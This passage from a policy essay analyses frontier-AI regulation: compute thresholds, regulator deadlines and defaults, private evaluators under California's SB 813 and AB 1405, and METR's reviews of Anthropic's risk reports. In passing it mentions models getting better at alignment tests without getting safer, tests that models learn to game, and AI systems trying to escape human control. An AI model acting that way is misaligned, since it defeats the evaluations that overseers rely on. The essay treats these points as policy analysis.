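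If flagged models are released from their duties whenever the regulator fails to act, flagging has little effect under a weak regulator. With these costs, a law that lets compute alone decide costs $500 million, and a regulator that finishes fewer than 28 of the 40 evaluations costs more. If the duties instead stay until the regulator finishes its evaluation, each finished evaluation lowers the cost on average, but if the regulator has no staff, compute alone still decides which models are regulated.

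The default also determines which models the regulator should examine first. If flagged models are exempt from the duties unless the regulator acts, it should start with the most worrying ones, because only an evaluation can bring them under the duties. If the duties apply until the regulator lifts them, it should start with the models that look most harmless, because an evaluation can only remove duties that already apply.

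The answer changes if a developer cannot release a flagged model until the regulator responds. One in five flagged models is dangerous, so blocking an unexamined model is worthwhile only if the block costs the developer of a harmless one less than $22.5 million. A month's delay could cost a large laboratory more than that. A regulator that receives 40 models a year but can examine only 25 will have a backlog of 45 after three years. The developer at the back of that queue would wait nearly two years, which is effectively a ban.

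American drug law uses both defaults. A company can start testing a new drug on people 30 days after the Food and Drug Administration receives its application, unless the agency objects, but it cannot sell the drug until the agency approves it. The tests expose a few supervised volunteers to the drug, far fewer people than might buy it.

Lawmakers could divide the duties for AI in a similar way. If the deadline passes without a decision, the security and incident-reporting duties could continue, and the developer could offer the model through its own website, since it can still withdraw the model from there. Publishing the parameters would have to wait for a decision, because nobody can recall them once they are public.

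Defaults also affect how people behave before the deadline. If a model is cleared when the regulator misses the deadline, its developer gains by answering slowly or by sending 50,000 pages. The law can counter this by starting the clock only when the file is complete, but then an official who wants more time can keep asking for documents. If the model stays on hold instead, the developer has a strong reason to hurry and the regulator has little reason to, because newspapers will blame an official who cleared a dangerous model but rarely notice one who delayed a harmless one.

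### What the existing offices can do

The European AI Office has most of what a regulator needs if compute only flags models. It has a scientific panel of 60 experts and enforcement powers, and it sent its first formal questions 22 days after those powers began in August 2026. That speed is encouraging, but checking the answers takes much more expertise than asking the questions. The office still lacks a deadline for deciding whether a model trained with more than 10^25 operations deserves an exemption.

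By contrast, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body in the Commerce Department, exists to do technical work. But federal oversight is still voluntary, so the center depends on developers' cooperation.

California's Office of Emergency Services mostly receives information under the state's frontier-model law. According to *SB 53* (2025), the September analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, developers above the threshold of 10^26 operations must report incidents to the office. The law also encourages developers to report incidents involving smaller models, and members of the public may report incidents too. Large developers confidentially send the office summaries of internal-use risks every three months or on another "reasonable schedule" that they specify.

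Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services must review developers' incident reports and may pass them on to other authorities. From January 2027 it must give the legislature an anonymised summary every year. But the law does not let it test a model, order a safeguard or stop a release. If a report were alarming, the office could only try to persuade the company to act or refer the matter to an authority with more power.

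From January 2027, large developers will fund New York's new office, giving it a steadier income than an office that has to ask for money every year. The office will have no safety standard that models must meet.

| Office | Main strength | Missing for a second stage |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Can demand access and order measures | A deadline for exemption decisions |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Technical testing | Power to compel developers |
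| California Office of Emergency Services | Incident reports and internal-risk summaries | Access to models and power to act on findings |
| New York's office | Rule-making and fees from developers | A standard for judging models |

*Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, concludes that California must strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem". Michael Chen, who co-wrote it, has since joined the Office of Emergency Services.

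### Private evaluators as a substitute

A state that lacks testers can rely on private ones, and two California laws of 9 September 2026 prepare for this. Under SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency will designate "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency can suspend them for conflicts of interest, false statements or poor cybersecurity (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors, and from January 2029 only those on it may sell audits of compliance with state law (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026).

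The statutes gave the agency until January 2028 to set its criteria for verification organisations and until January 2029 to open the register. After the summer's hacking incidents, the governor brought these deadlines forward to May and December 2027 in the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026).

These laws don't yet amount to a second stage, because under SB 813 no developer has to hire a verification organisation. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework". A model could be trained with more than 10^26 operations, and even have a very poor safety record, without any of these organisations examining it.

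The state also won't decide what counts as safe enough. An earlier version of the bill would have created a state commission to publish minimum and advanced safety standards, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) explains. The final law dropped the commission. Each organisation proposes its own benchmarks and methods when it applies for designation, and the agency judges whether the organisation is competent. Two organisations could therefore examine the same model, reach opposite conclusions and both keep their designation.

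Payment is also a problem. A verification organisation may charge the company it assesses market rates, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. This stops the company from paying for a pass, but the organisation may still hope to be hired again. Rif Saurous, of the non-profit evaluator METR, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI laboratories, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026).

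Even soft pressure on an evaluator could stop the second stage from being worthwhile. In the invented example, this happened once the evaluation's sensitivity fell from 90% to about 66%. Sensitivity would fall that far if the evaluator explained away just over a quarter of its justified alarms.

An early version of AB 1405 barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. Lawmakers weakened this protection, and the enacted version bars auditors from seeking or accepting a job with the company only while they are taking part in the audit. They can start job talks the day after they finish.

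On the other hand, a lenient certificate is worth less to a developer than it would have been under the first version of SB 813. That version would have given certified developers a defence against some civil claims, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become one of the certifying bodies, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* analysis. Under the final law, a court may consider an audit but need not treat it as conclusive.

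The state still bears some of the cost when it uses private evaluators. Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) reports the agency's estimate that running an earlier version of the auditor scheme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. That would pay for five to ten model evaluations at the $1 million each assumed here.

### What METR could and could not establish

METR's work with Anthropic shows what a private second stage can currently achieve. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of its models causing a catastrophe through misalignment (pursuing aims their developers did not intend) was low. METR gave its assessment in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026).

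Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that their own methods would have detected a higher risk.

That doubt is the most important finding for anyone who wants compute to be only a filter. It means the evaluation's sensitivity, 90% in the invented example, is unknown for this kind of danger. A model might pass because it is safe or because the test cannot detect the problem. The reassurance also depends on the model's limited abilities, so it may not apply to the next model.

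The review was also fairly light. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed any passage. It removed nothing, and the conclusions stayed the same. But when a company can block reviews, even favourable published ones are less informative, because the public never sees those it blocks.

Anthropic announced new terms in October. Under *An update on independent evaluators*, six METR staff would have access much like an employee's, and Anthropic would give up its veto but keep a right to make narrow redactions. The first results, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), came on 5 November. The evaluators could publish their main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move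 faster.

A public regulator can read a company's secret evidence and act on it while keeping it confidential, whereas a private evaluator without legal powers can do little except publish. If the company redacts the evidence, readers have to trust the evaluator's judgement.

More access did produce a more pointed finding. METR drew on extensive private data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The evaluators agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but they thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. The review came out 113 days after that date. METR had no legal deadline and might have been faster under one, but a 90-day hold on release would have ended before the review was published.

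SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic and has only authority that Anthropic can take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre alongside some of those employees. The point about authority is hard to answer, because Anthropic likens its embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor.

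The charge of being too close is less convincing when applied to METR's conclusions. METR's earlier *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. An evaluator afraid of giving offense would probably have written something milder. Still, lawmakers can't assume that every evaluator will be as frank, particularly if frank ones get less work.

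Independent evaluators would still lack settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, a problem Cotra (2026) describes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training has made a model safer or only better at the tests. Cotra worries that talk of auditing is premature because auditors have so little to audit against. Civil servants would face the same difficulty as METR.

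A second stage can therefore count for more with some dangers than with others. A law could let a good test result end the duties that concern a specific, testable ability, such as help with pathogens, while monitoring and security duties continue. Compute would still decide whether those remaining duties apply, but only where nobody yet has a better way to decide.

### California's proposed powers

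The state's November report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, proposes measures that would fill several of these gaps. The state would set safety standards and license evaluators, and it could revoke the licence of an evaluator that lost its independence or expertise. According to Lost Coast Outpost, the state would also consider assigning evaluators to companies itself. Assignment would do more than any of the other proposals to relieve the soft pressure Saurous described, because an evaluator would no longer need a laboratory's goodwill to get its next job. It works only if there are several qualified evaluators to choose from.

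Developers would have to report a critical safety incident within 48 hours instead of 15 days. They would also have to disclose how much compute they use to automate AI research and show that they can shut their models down. State officials could order an emergency shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system. Whistleblower protection would extend to former employees and to contractors, whom lawmakers had removed from SB 53 in 2025.

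These powers would give California access, a standard and a way to act on findings. The proposals as reported don't say what happens when an evaluation is late, so the legislature would have to decide. That decision matters more if testing is required "through all stages" of development, in the words of the Governor of California. If a developer can't start the next stage until the previous evaluation is complete, each late report delays all later stages.

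Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has asked for a similar structure. He wants models above a compute threshold to undergo mandatory testing by a qualified third party for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release. The tests give the compute filter a real second stage, but that stage relies on a loss-of-control test, the kind METR's reviewers trusted least.

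### Discretion and the courts

Giving officials more power also gives them more discretion. An expert can notice that a model is weak at everything except virology, or drop a test that models have learned to game. No formula written in advance will do this as well, which is the advantage of what Kaplow calls a standard. But discretion also lets an official favour a friend or give in to a minister.

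Few people understand frontier models well enough to regulate them, and they move between the same employers. Chen went to a California regulator after working on the Carnegie report, and his co-writer Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar went to Anthropic. Nothing suggests that either acted improperly, and such moves spread knowledge, but an official may be assessing a former colleague or a future employer. A regulator that hired only people without industry ties would have far fewer experts to choose from.

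A shutdown power makes political pressure harder to avoid, because an official who can order a shutdown can also threaten one. On a visit to Washington, Governor Newsom, whom many expect to run for president, presented California's recommendations as a model for legislation. A future governor might want to look tough on an unpopular company or spare a large local employer. Limiting shutdowns to companies that refuse to contain a dangerous system, as the report proposes, makes both kinds of abuse easier to recognise.

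A regulator can treat developers unequally without any bad motive. Two teams of testers may try different prompts on similar models and get different results, so one developer faces a year of duties and its rival faces none. Publishing the reasons for each decision would expose such differences, but those reasons may contain secrets that developers want protected.

Courts provide a check on the regulator. A judge can easily decide whether a model exceeded 10^26 operations or whether an official ignored a deadline, but will find it much harder to decide whether a test of deception was good enough. EU courts reviewing complex technical assessments mostly look for manifest errors. American federal courts ask whether an agency explained its decision reasonably, and since the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* ruling they no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. A judge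 may therefore have the final say on what a vague phrase such as "catastrophic risk" means.

Under Article 265 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a company can also call on the Commission to act and sue if it takes no position within two months. A developer waiting for an exemption under the AI Act might use this. But winning would probably only force the Commission to make a decision, which could still go against the developer, and the case could outlast the model's commercial life.

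A 90-day suspension order under the FRONTIER Act could end before any court had ruled on it, unless a judge acted quickly. Lawmakers also have to say whether an order stays in force during an appeal. If it does, a mistaken order keeps restricting the developer while the case lasts, but if appeals pause orders, a developer can keep a dangerous model running simply by appealing.

### Who may move the line?

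A regulator should be able to adjust the compute threshold based on what it learns from its evaluations. If testers keep finding dangerous models just above the threshold, there are probably more just below it. Governments differ in who may change the threshold.

| Law or bill | Who can change the compute threshold? | What stands in the way? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission, by delegated act | Parliament or the Council can object |
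| SB 1047 | The Government Operations Agency, by regulation | A separate board had to approve |
| SB 53, July 2025 | The Attorney General, by regulation | The ordinary rule-making procedure |
| SB 53, final | The legislature | It has to pass a new law |
| FRONTIER Act | An official can raise it; only Congress can lower it | A 180-day wait, or a new law |

A delegated act is a rule by which the Commission amends technical parts of an EU law. Parliament and the Council have three months to object, or six if either asks for more time. The AI Act requires the Commission to update the compute threshold by delegated act when better algorithms or more efficient hardware make it outdated.

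California has steadily moved the decision away from officials. Under SB 1047, an agency would have written the new definition, subject to a board's approval, according to the bill digest on LegiPlex. SB 53 at first gave the job to the Attorney General, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) reported that July, but lawmakers removed the power by September to meet opponents' concerns. It was reasonable to object that the same elected prosecutor would have both decided whom the law covered and sued violators, but lawmakers could have given the power to another office instead of abolishing it.

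The California Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but the legislature doesn't have to follow its recommendations. The department took public comments until 1 June 2026, and its first report is due by 1 January 2027.

The law also limits what the department is likely to recommend. The department must prefer definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify. Heim and Koessler chose compute for these qualities, and a definition based on dangerous abilities would be weak on all three. The department can therefore recommend a lower compute threshold more easily than a different kind of test. It must also follow any federal definition consistent with the state law's purposes, so if Congress adopted the FRONTIER Act's threshold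 of 10^26, California would have another reason to keep the same number.

The slow procedure has a cost. Suppose the legislature acts on the first report in 2027. California laws normally take effect the following January, 19 months after the department stopped taking comments. If training efficiency triples every year, Nesov's rough guess for 2026, a number that fitted the evidence in June 2026 would be nearly six times too high when it came into force:

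3^(19/12) ≈ 5.7

The EU's three-month objection period would account for a factor of only about 1.3, but the Commission would also need time to draft the change.

Officials should have more freedom to move the threshold when crossing it has lighter consequences. If lowering it means only that 30 more developers file a notice or undergo an evaluation, an agency can make the change and correct a mistake the next year. If lowering it subjects those developers to a ban or costly permanent duties, the case for requiring a vote by elected lawmakers is much stronger. SB 53's lighter tier requires little more than a short report and notice of serious incidents, yet changing its threshold takes an act of the legislature, just as it does for the heavier tier.
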